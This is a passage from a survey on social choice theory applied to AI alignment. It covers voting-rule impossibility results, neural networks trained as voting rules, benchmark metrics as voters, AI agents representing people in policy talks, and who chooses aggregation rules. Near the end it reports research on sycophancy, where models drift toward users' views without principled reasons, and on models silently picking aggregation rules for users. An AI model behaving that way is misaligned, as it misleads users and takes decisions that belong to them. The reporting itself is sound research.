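Adding judges reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of judges doubles, each judge must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The developer also has to record who made each comparison.

The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that a policy can set every feature independently. With enough data, it pushes each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the median weight, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Each vote has only two options, so a judge gains nothing by lying. In real text, features often occur together, as when a more thorough answer is also longer, and a judge might then gain by misreporting its view of one feature to influence the other.

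Majority votes also don't record how strongly judges feel. If 60% of judges give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −4, the average is −1 but the median is 1, so the method maximises a feature that lowers the average reward. Adding more judges from the same population wouldn't correct this, because the claimed improvement with more judges depends on the median weight approaching the average weight.

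## Neural networks as the voting rule, and how often each condition fails

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem prove that every acceptable rule fails on some profile, but they would hold even if each rule failed on only one profile in millions. A designer choosing a rule for a panel of agents also needs to know how often each rule fails, and whether a neural network could learn one that fails less often.

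Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, estimated how often 13 voting rules break fairness conditions by generating 10,000 random profiles for each setting. The table gives the share of profiles on which a rule breaks a condition when every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking (impartial culture).

| Rule and condition | Voters | 3 options | 4 options | 6 options |
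|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority, consistent ranking | 3 | 5.5% | 17.1% | 48.9% |
| Pairwise majority, consistent ranking | 10,000 | 9.2% | 27.4% | 68.6% |
| Borda, independence | 3 | 97.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Plurality, unanimity | 3 | 2.7% | 17.9% | 63.1% |
| Plurality, unanimity | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first figure can be checked by hand. Three voters with strict rankings of three options can form 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Plurality can violate unanimity only among options that no voter ranks first. With three voters and six options there are at least three such options, so small AI panels are much more likely to have this problem than electorates.

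The Borda figures come from a strict test, which counts a profile as a violation if the collective order of even one pair differs in any of 500 other random profiles with the same votes on that pair.

### Turning ballots into numbers and conditions into penalties

The networks in the previous section cast ballots and searched for cases where misreporting their preferences would benefit them. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) instead used a network as the voting rule, so that it reads a profile and returns the winners. They call this approach axiomatic deep voting.

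The encoding turns each option on a ballot into a row of digits with a single 1. With three options, a is 100, b is 010 and c is 001, so the ballot b, c, a becomes 010 001 100. Zeros fill the empty places when a profile has fewer voters or options than the network can accept. The network gives each option a number between 0 and 1, and every option above 0.5 wins, so there can be ties.

The researchers compared three architectures:

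- A multilayer perceptron reads the whole profile as one long list of digits.
- A convolutional network reads it as an image with one column per voter. Its filters look for patterns down each ballot and across neighbouring voters.
- A word-embedding classifier treats each ranking as a word and the profile as a sentence. It converts every ranking into a vector, averages the vectors and picks the winners from the average.

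An average doesn't depend on the order of the voters, so the third network satisfies anonymity by design. In the other two, each voter has a fixed place in the input, so swapping two voters may change the output.

To imitate a known rule, a network trains on profiles labelled with that rule's winners. Training it to satisfy a condition is less straightforward, because training works by small adjustments, and a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't indicate which adjustment would help. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore replace each condition with a penalty that shrinks gradually as the network comes closer to satisfying it. For anonymity, they shuffle the voters N times and measure how much the output changes:

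$$L_A(f,P)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\Big(f(P),\,f\big(\pi_r(P)\big)\Big)$$

Here π<sub>r</sub>(P) is the profile after the r-th shuffle, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two outputs match and grows as they differ more. The penalties for neutrality, unanimity, independence and electing the Condorcet winner work similarly. A further penalty applies when the network selects no winner, since it could otherwise satisfy several conditions that way.

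### Accurate networks that depend on names

In the first experiment, the networks learned plurality, Borda and Copeland from examples. They were accurate and all satisfied unanimity, but they often violated other conditions that the three rules always satisfy. The word-embedding network trained on plurality identified exactly the right winners in 95.4% of profiles, yet failed the neutrality test in 19.5%. The other two networks also violated anonymity frequently, so the order in which a program listed the agents could have changed the winner.

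The gap between accuracy and neutrality is partly an effect of the test. A profile passes only if the result holds under all 50 renamings of the options, so an independent 0.43% chance of failure at each renaming would produce the 19.5% failure rate. Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that this makes the result less surprising, but the network still doesn't reliably treat options equally.

A network's accuracy can be misleading about which voting rule it has learned. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite earlier work in which a small network was trained on plurality winners, with seven voters and three options, but matched Borda more often (95% of cases) than plurality (86%).

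The second experiment tried to teach the conditions by example. The researchers took labelled profiles, renamed the options or shuffled the voters, changed the labels to match, and added the results to the training data. This worked no better than adding the same number of fresh profiles, and for neutrality it was often slightly worse. It did reduce the need for fresh data, since networks trained on 10% fresh profiles and 90% renamed copies were often about as accurate as those trained only on fresh ones. This would be useful if the profiles came from real votes.

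### Rules that no one designed

In the third experiment, the networks trained only on the penalties, not on any known rule. The table shows how often each rule satisfied each condition on 400 random profiles with up to 55 voters and five options. Stable Voting is a recent refinement of Split Cycle.

| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet winner | Unanimity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
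| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Borda | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 37.2% |
| Copeland | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.0% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 77.8% | 75.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional network | 85.2% | 67.2% | 92.0% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Word-embedding network | 100% | 72.5% | 94.2% | 100% | 41.8% |
| The same, averaged over renamings | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | 41.2% |

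The perceptron failed anonymity on more than a fifth of profiles even though its training penalised these failures directly. The version in the last row achieves neutrality by running the network on every renaming of the options (at most 120), translating the results back and averaging them. This method can't give the other two networks anonymity, because 55 voters can be listed in about 10<sup>73</sup> orders.

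The independence scores look much better than Pandit and Cutrone's, but the tests differ. Hornischer and Terzopoulou check only whether a loser could overtake a winner, and they draw the number of options at random. About a quarter of the profiles that could test independence probably had only two options, where any sensible rule passes. That would explain why the weakest rules in the full results score about 25%. On profiles with three or more options, Borda's score would then fall from 37.2% to roughly 16%, and the averaged network's from 41.2% to roughly 22%.

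The averaged network performs about as well as the best known rule. Stable Voting did slightly better in the table, but the network did better when the researchers repeated the test five times. The network also did better when voters preferred options close to them in space, but not when ballots were noisy copies of one shared ranking or when voters tended to repeat earlier ballots.

More training didn't remove the conflict between conditions. Over three further rounds, the averaged network's Condorcet score rose from 97.5% to 100%, but its independence score fell from 46% to 32%, although the final round included a penalty for violating independence.

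Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe the learned rule as substantially different from existing ones, since it picks exactly the same winners as Stable Voting, the closest known rule, in only about 91% of profiles. But most of the differences are about ties, since in about 98% of profiles one rule's winners include all of the other's.

Later networks build in more of the symmetry. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) represents voters and candidates as nodes of a graph, which guarantees anonymity and neutrality. A thesis by Pu (2025) uses a transformer that satisfies anonymity almost as well as the known rules do, but does not guarantee it.

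A voting rule can violate fewer conditions on average than another and still violate some of them more often. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, trained networks to elect committees. For each training profile, they searched all possible committees for the one that violated the fewest of 13 conditions. With seven options and 50 voters, the network violated 1.7% of conditions on average and a committee version of Borda violated 2.1%, while the lowest possible rate was 0.9%. The network's lead comes entirely from the Condorcet condition, which it violated in 1.5% of cases and Borda in 12.5%. Without that condition, Borda's average would be 1.3% and the network's 1.7%. The network was worse at protecting groups. One condition requires that a group large enough to deserve some seats gets the options it unanimously ranks on top, and the network violated it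 in 6.1% of cases, compared with 4.4% for Borda.

### Grading a violation

A violation rate treats a swap between the last two options like a complete reversal of the ranking. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, instead grade each profile from 0 to 1. Their independence score removes each option in turn and checks how much the order of the others changes:

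$$\sigma_{\text{IIA}}=1-\frac{\sum_{C} d\big(f(P^{C}),\,f(P)^{C}\big)}{m\binom{m-1}{2}}$$

P<sup>C</sup> is the profile without option C, f(P)<sup>C</sup> is the original collective ranking with C removed, and d counts the pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. The denominator is the largest possible total for m options.

The unanimity score depends on M, the smallest share of voters who agree with the collective ranking on any pair of alternatives. The score is M/(1 − M) if M is below one half and 1 otherwise. It is zero only when the rule contradicts a unanimous preference.

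In the five-agent example from the first section, three agents rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The Borda rule ranks them b, a, c. Removing c puts a ahead of b, which is one swap, while removing a or b changes nothing. The denominator is 3 × 1 = 3, so the independence score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The pair with the least support is b over a, which only two of the five agents prefer, so M is 0.4 and the unanimity score is 0.4/0.6, also 0.67. The Copeland rule ranks the options a, b, c and scores 1 on both measures here, although it breaks independence on other profiles.

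Arrow's theorem also holds for these scores. If a rule scores 1 on independence and more than 0 on unanimity in every profile, it must be a dictatorship.

Sana and colleagues applied the scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections, and the Borda rule most often came first on both. In one election with five candidates, it scored 0.93 on independence, which means two swaps out of a possible 30. The Borda rule would almost certainly fail Pandit and Cutrone's test on a profile of that size. The two findings can both be right because the test checks whether any change in the other rankings could reverse the order of a pair, while the score measures how much the result changes when one candidate leaves.

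The unanimity score measures majority rule, since a rule gets a perfect score only if it follows every majority. Plurality scored 0.44 in the same election because it ranked one pair of candidates in an order that only about 31% of voters shared. Sana and colleagues avoid calling these scores measures of fairness, and point out that the scores could conflict with proportional representation.

### Rankings that can't form a cycle

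All these simulations draw rankings from an assumed distribution. Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain allows every possible combination of rankings, but real agents may never produce most of them.

Limiting the range of rankings can prevent cycles, as single-peaked rankings show. In these rankings, voters like options less the further they are from their favourite along a shared line. Suppose again that the draft replies run from short to long in the order a, b, c, and that every agent's ranking is single-peaked. No agent can rank b last, because b lies between the other two. An agent that prefers a to b must therefore rank them a, b, c. If a majority prefers a to b, that majority also prefers a to c, which rules out the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The opposite cycle is also impossible, because everyone who prefers c to b also prefers c to a.

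With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so the argument holds for any number of options. Pairwise majority then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

Rankings are group-separable if any set of three or more options can be split into two groups such that every voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better. For example, suppose a is in English, b and c are in French, and every agent ranks by language first. Then a is always first or last, so any agent that prefers a to b also prefers a to c, which again rules out a cycle.

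In the opening example, each draft came first on one ballot, second on another and last on the third. Neither restriction applied, because every draft was in the middle on one ballot and last on another.

### Performance metrics as voters over AI models

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such structure in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. The models are the options and the performance metrics are the voters. Accuracy, running time and output length each give a ranking of the models, and the benchmark has to combine these rankings.

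The main data come from HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for language models on 57 exam subjects. On formal logic, accuracy ranks three models in the order GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5. Running time ranks them Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and output length ranks them GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. These rankings form the same cycle as those of the three agents and their drafts. The Borda rule avoids cycles, but its ranking of two models can depend on which other models are included. On world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

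The researchers tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of three to six metrics. The majority ranking was consistent in 93.7% of the resulting profiles, compared with 66.6% of random profiles of the same size. How much structure there was depended on the metrics:

| Three metrics used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
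| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow around the right answer. A panel of three of them is close to one voter counted three times and, as expected, produces no cycles. The last row is a better guide to voters with different priorities, and about one profile in five in that row had no consistent majority ranking.

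Structure was rarer in a second collection, OpenML, where only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions the researchers tested. Even so, 40 of the 80 gave a consistent majority ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. This is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary to prevent cycles.

Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing each profile and using pairwise majority if it gives a consistent ranking. If it doesn't, they recommend choosing the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, choosing from the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. This is sensible advice, but a procedure that switches methods when majority preferences form a cycle has to handle every profile, so Arrow's theorem applies again if the procedure always returns a full ranking. The theorem stops applying only when the designer has grounds to expect structure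 in every profile the rule will be used on.

### Rates and guarantees

A rule's failure rate depends on the distribution of profiles. Sana and colleagues note that researchers widely regard uniform random rankings as unrealistic, and Pandit and Cutrone warn that skewed preferences could give different results. More structured preferences don't always reduce failures. Single-peaked rankings prevent cycles under pairwise majority, but Caiata and colleagues found that most committee rules violated more conditions when preferences were highly structured. If all options have similar support, almost any committee is acceptable, whereas clear preferences make more committees unacceptable. A developer who combines learned orderings would therefore have to measure failure rates on profiles from their own fitted models.

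Even a reliable rate does not guarantee that a particular decision will satisfy the condition. If a rule satisfies a condition in 99% of cases and a panel makes 1,000 decisions a day, about ten of them will violate it. The linear reward models described earlier violated only about 2% of unanimous preferences, but each time they ranked a response above one that every judge preferred to it.

The failures may also be concentrated in the profiles where someone gains from them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to learned rules too. Developers can train a rule against simulated attackers and measure how often the attacks succeed, but an agent that wants to manipulate a vote will search for the profiles where attacks still work.

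Some conditions can be guaranteed in every profile. A network whose architecture averages over voters is always anonymous. A program can also check each result for a violation of unanimity, or for a Condorcet winner that lost, and correct it before anyone acts on it. Independence can't be checked from a single result, because finding a violation requires comparing that result with the one the network would give for ballots that the agents didn't cast.

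## AI agents that stand for groups of people

When an AI agent's ranking represents a person's views, that person may have to live with the result of a poor voting rule. Several research groups have built systems in which a language model argues for someone, predicts their ratings, or writes statements on behalf of a population.

### Agents that draft a policy

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) describes agents that each represent one person in a policy discussion. In an initial interview, the agent asks the person how to divide a budget and then asks two follow-up questions. Its instructions forbid it to invent views for the person or accept a proposal on their behalf, but it may change the position it argues for if the discussion undermines the person's reasons.

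Five agents then discuss the topic under aliases, each sending one message per round. After every round, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafts or revises the policy, and its last draft is final. The agents never vote, and no formula derives the policy from their positions, so the procedure guarantees neither unanimity nor anonymity.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people wrote policies for AI swarms, large groups of cooperating agents. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups they hadn't joined. Every discussion ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To create conflict, the researchers switched to budgets with four priorities, where more money for one means less for the others.

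They measured influence by the overlap between a person's preferred budget and the final one. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group decides on 25 for each, the overlap is 80%. In nearly 6,000 discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later in the round. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models and Mistral Large the least. A second experiment used only Gemini models and gave these results:

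| Difference | Gain in overlap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Taking part, compared with other groups' budgets | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating the person's preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

The figures for message length and cooperativeness assume that the reported effect is the same at every step. On that assumption, writing long messages is worth more than half as much as taking part at all. This violates anonymity, because the budget tends to move towards whoever has the pushier agent. Drawing the speaking order at random would at least remove that advantage on average.

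Agents did no better by exaggerating the numbers they asked for than by stating them honestly. Exaggerating would help if the Policy Writer simply averaged the agents' requests. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because agents told to exaggerate had to wait for the first draft before naming any numbers.

### The test with 746 participants

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In direct discussion, the participant talked with four AI agents playing other people. With pluralistic agents, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place. In the single-AI baseline, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

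Participants rated direct discussion 7.6, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the differences between these ratings, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Pluralistic agents over single AI | Direct discussion over single AI | Share of the gap closed by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
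| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The researchers highlight the 68% and the 82%. The other two percentages, calculated from their rounded results, show that the 68% comes from the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures. Pluralistic agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

The participants never deliberated with other people, and they split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare pluralistic agents with a discussion among humans. The study also used topics that participants could discuss themselves, while the method is most promising for technical or confidential matters that they couldn't discuss themselves.

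Anthis and colleagues warn that people could manipulate the outcome through the instructions they give their agents, and 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this. Participants also worried about bias and a loss of diversity. People who send an agent may also have less chance to reconsider their own views. Participants' preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agents' discussion. The researchers recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it.

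### How faithful the representatives are

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and said nothing they wouldn't say, but these judgments explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and participants with less cooperative agents viewed being represented more favorably, relative to speaking for themselves. If everyone chose a stubborn agent for this reason, the advantage would disappear and the discussion might get worse.

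Feeling well represented is a weak test of accuracy, since the agents mostly sent messages of 5 to 15 words. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tested predictions directly in *Generative Social Choice*. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and rate five statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o read each person's answers and four of the ratings, then predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. For pairs of ratings that differed, it got the order right 86.7% of the time, and most of its mistakes were between neighbouring ratings.

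An agent that represents its group's views accurately at the start of a debate may stop doing so as the debate goes on. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent several legitimate sets of values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three forms, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

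**Overton pluralism** means that the answer covers the range of views people hold and can defend. Here the answer might describe expanding access broadly, expanding it with exemptions, and keeping current access. Nobody has to rank these views, but someone must decide which to include, and that is already a limited form of aggregation. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that it is unclear what counts as "reasonable", and for whom.

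**Steerable pluralism** means the model follows a perspective the user chooses, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. No aggregation happens if every user can choose separately, but it still happens when several users need one answer or when a developer decides which perspectives to allow.

**Distributional pluralism** means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, for instance 50%, 30% and 20% for the three views. This does aggregate views, because the target distribution is an average of everyone's answers. Giving a user one answer drawn from this distribution is equivalent to random dictatorship.

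A model can match a population's average and still be seriously wrong about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups are the same size, and one chooses option A 80% of the time while the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps these figures matches the overall 50% but misrepresents both groups. The choice of population matters too. Ratto and colleagues suggest showing users which populations an answer draws on. They also suggest weighting contributions by expertise or equity as well as numbers, which would violate the anonymity condition.

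None of the three forms settles what the city should do. An agent can describe every view or give different residents different answers, but the city still has to decide whether to allow cars on each street.

### A proportional set of statements

Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced, specifies exactly how much space each view should get, which Overton pluralism leaves open. A language model writes k statements on behalf of n people, and each statement represents an equal share of them. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

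The researchers' fairness condition, balanced justified representation, requires that n people can be matched to k statements, n/k to each, so that no group has a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if it contains at least n/k people and all of them would rate some statement at or above a certain level, but every member rates their matched statement below that level.

Their procedure meets the condition if the language model predicts ratings perfectly and can find the best statement for any group:

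1. Among all possible statements, find the one whose 20th-highest rating is highest.
2. Match it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

If 20 people would all rate some statement "excellent", at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate "excellent". When the first of them was matched, all 20 were still waiting, so the procedure could have chosen the statement they all rate "excellent". Whatever it chose must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as good, so the first person matched also rated that choice "excellent".

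The argument assumes that "excellent" means the same to everyone. A stronger condition avoids this assumption by letting a group complain whenever all its members prefer some other statement to the ones they were matched with, but Fish and colleagues show that this condition can be impossible to satisfy.

The abortion study used five statements written from the first 100 participants' answers and showed them to 100 new people. Each new participant was matched to one statement, and 84 said that it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This doesn't show that they would accept the other four statements or a policy based on all five.

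Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) explain in *Generative Social Choice* why the equal shares matter. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A summary with one statement for each side gives everyone a statement they like, but makes the opinions look equally common. Under the balanced condition, the majority view gets nine tenths of the text.

They also drop the assumption of perfect predictions. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow, ruling out complaints only from groups that are somewhat larger than the usual minimum and whose members would also gain by a wider margin. Their system, PROSE, uses GPT-4o and needs only people's free text and a target length. It did better than four simpler methods on drug reviews and an online debate about city improvements.

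The amount the model can read at once can also limit the guarantee. If it can find the best statement only for groups of up to 16 of the 100 people, no procedure can guarantee representation by five statements. In the worst case, every small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes, and the model returns these instead of statements with wider support. Fish and colleagues prove that random samples are enough if preferences have some structure. The required sample size grows with the fourth power of the number of statements (5<sup>4</sup> = 625 for five statements), but doesn't depend on the size of the population.

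### What a sample of people can guarantee

Developers of language models usually have a few judgments from each of many people, spread over many questions. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks what such data can guarantee for the whole population. Each data point is one person's preference on one issue, with the person and the issue both drawn at random. The collective result must come from a limited set of candidates, such as the models that training could produce.

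If every issue is a yes-or-no question, majority voting picks the candidate that agrees with the most data points. Qiu proves that its agreement with the population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within 2ε of the best candidate's if the number of data points is at least

$$\frac{c\,d}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log d+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every combination of answers. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as much data.

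This guarantee covers average agreement, not proportional representation. If the same 60% of people outvote the same 40% on every issue, the model with the highest average agreement always chooses what the majority prefers, and the minority loses every decision. The guarantee also requires a random sample, which developers don't have if they rely on whichever annotators are available.

With three or more outcomes per issue, a version of Arrow's theorem applies. Qiu's data points are anonymous, so there can be no dictator. But when any combination of rankings is a possible result, no method can satisfy all three of unanimity, independence and convergence. Convergence means that, unless the population is evenly split, the collective order of two outcomes settles as the sample grows, which excludes persistent randomness.

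Limits on the possible results can remove the conflict. Suppose a jury must not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. It can then always make its recommendation for the smaller burglary more lenient, but it can't always make it harsher. Qiu proves that the impossibility depends on whether such permitted changes can form a cycle of three or more outcomes on the same issue. Here they can't, because they all go from prison towards acquittal. Pretraining may limit a language model in a similar way, but it would then rule out some collective choices in advance.

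### Sen's paradox

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) argues that no democratic process can align an AI system with everyone. He relies on Arrow's theorem and on a result by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's result requires neither independence of irrelevant alternatives nor a transitive collective ranking.

Sen's original example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom he calls Prude and Lewd. From best to worst, they rank the options as follows:

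| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than expose Lewd to it, and Lewd thinks it would do Prude good. Now apply two principles, that people should decide their own private matters and that the group should respect unanimous preferences:

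1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude decides, so nobody should read it.
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, so Lewd should read it.
3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Prude should read it.

Each option loses to another, so no choice respects both principles. Sen proved that no rule covering all possible preferences can always follow unanimous preferences and also give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

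Mishra concludes that an AI system trained democratically on human feedback will always violate some users' private preferences. He recommends building models for specific groups and requiring developers to disclose their voting rules.

Mishra's example doesn't produce the paradox. Two judges rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. The first judge ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra appeals to individual rights to rank "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". The result is a consistent ranking of "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist", which also respects the judges' only unanimous preference, for "complicated" over "fascist".

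The theorem is sound, but it doesn't rule out a system that respects every user's private choices. A steerable assistant could let each user decide their own matters, though it would sometimes have to override a unanimous preference about other people's choices. In Sen's example, Lewd would get the book although both Lewd and Prude would rather Prude had it. Many people would accept that. When a model must instead give everyone the same description of a political party, it is hard to see why any one judge should have a right to decide what it says.

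Mishra also overstates Arrow's theorem when he says it prevents a voting rule from treating all judges equally. The Borda rule and instant-runoff both treat them equally but violate independence.

### Usable rules that disagree

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from Arrow's theorem. Once designers weaken independence, many usable rules remain, and social choice theory can help compare them. However, the rules may disagree completely. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

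| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda rule elects C, instant-runoff elects A, and ranked pairs elects B.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest predicting how each of many representative people would rate the possible responses, then combining those ratings with a chosen rule, either during training or each time the model answers. Another option is to build several AI systems so that people who disagree can use different ones. Building several systems comes closest to answering Sen's problem, but a government may need one system for everyone, and systems with different goals might come into conflict.

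Later work shows that the conditions are easier to meet when the question is which responses are acceptable, not which is best. Dong and colleagues study rules that accept every option approved by at least a fixed share of people. They prove that only these rules judge each option independently of the others while also treating voters equally, treating equivalent options alike and never rejecting an option because it gained an approval.

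Under a fixed threshold, scattered disapproval counts the same as the strong objections of a united minority. The researchers therefore propose a rule that combines a majority threshold with minority veto rights. Under this rule, a group's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option.

### Who chooses the rule

If reasonable rules give different results, whoever chooses the rule has power over the outcome. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether language models leave this choice to their users. In each case, two people had rated five options, and a model had to recommend one. Here is one of the cases:

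| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

When an AI agent chooses for a group, the option with the highest total rating may differ from the one that is best for whoever is less satisfied. Du tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus handle this conflict, collecting 18,000 responses based on invented ratings and real film ratings. When the two rules favored different options and the prompt didn't specify who should choose between the rules, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. If the users had kept that choice for themselves, the models almost never recommended a single option, and instead explained the alternatives and asked which rule to use. If the users had delegated the choice, the models always recommended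 one option.

The models didn't follow a common rule when the choice was left to them. With the invented ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest sum 79% of the time, Claude 53% and Qwen 81%. With the film ratings, the figures were 58%, 41% and 86%. Repeating an identical prompt that left the choice of rule open changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases. The models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so the variation didn't come from an inability to apply them. Du's cases involved only two people and explicit numbers, but the Policy Writer in Anthis and colleagues' system can similarly decide how to combine conflicting requests.

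Developers make choices like these well before a user types a prompt. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say throughout development, including in whether to build a system, what data to use and what to train it for. They want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, to decide how much weight each group gets. Such a council would still need a rule for its own decisions, and someone would have to choose that rule before the council's first vote. If developers disclosed their rules, as Mishra proposes, outsiders could at least see which ones they chose.

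### Disagreement that aggregation hides

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a model can represent a population well on average and still hide disagreement from each user. Suppose half of all users support a policy, half oppose it, and the model agrees with each user. Its answers overall match the population's split exactly, but it never shows any user the opposing view.

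Vishwarupe and colleagues call for models to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for good reasons. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often moved towards the user's view without giving a principled reason. Both models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as principled.

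Their criticism concerns conversations, but a collective decision can hide disagreement too. Disagreement is visible in a set of conflicting statements but not in a single budget. If the Policy Writer gives a priority 25% of the money, everyone may have wanted 25%, or half the group may have wanted 50% and the other half nothing. Publishing each person's preferred budget next to the final one would show which was the case.
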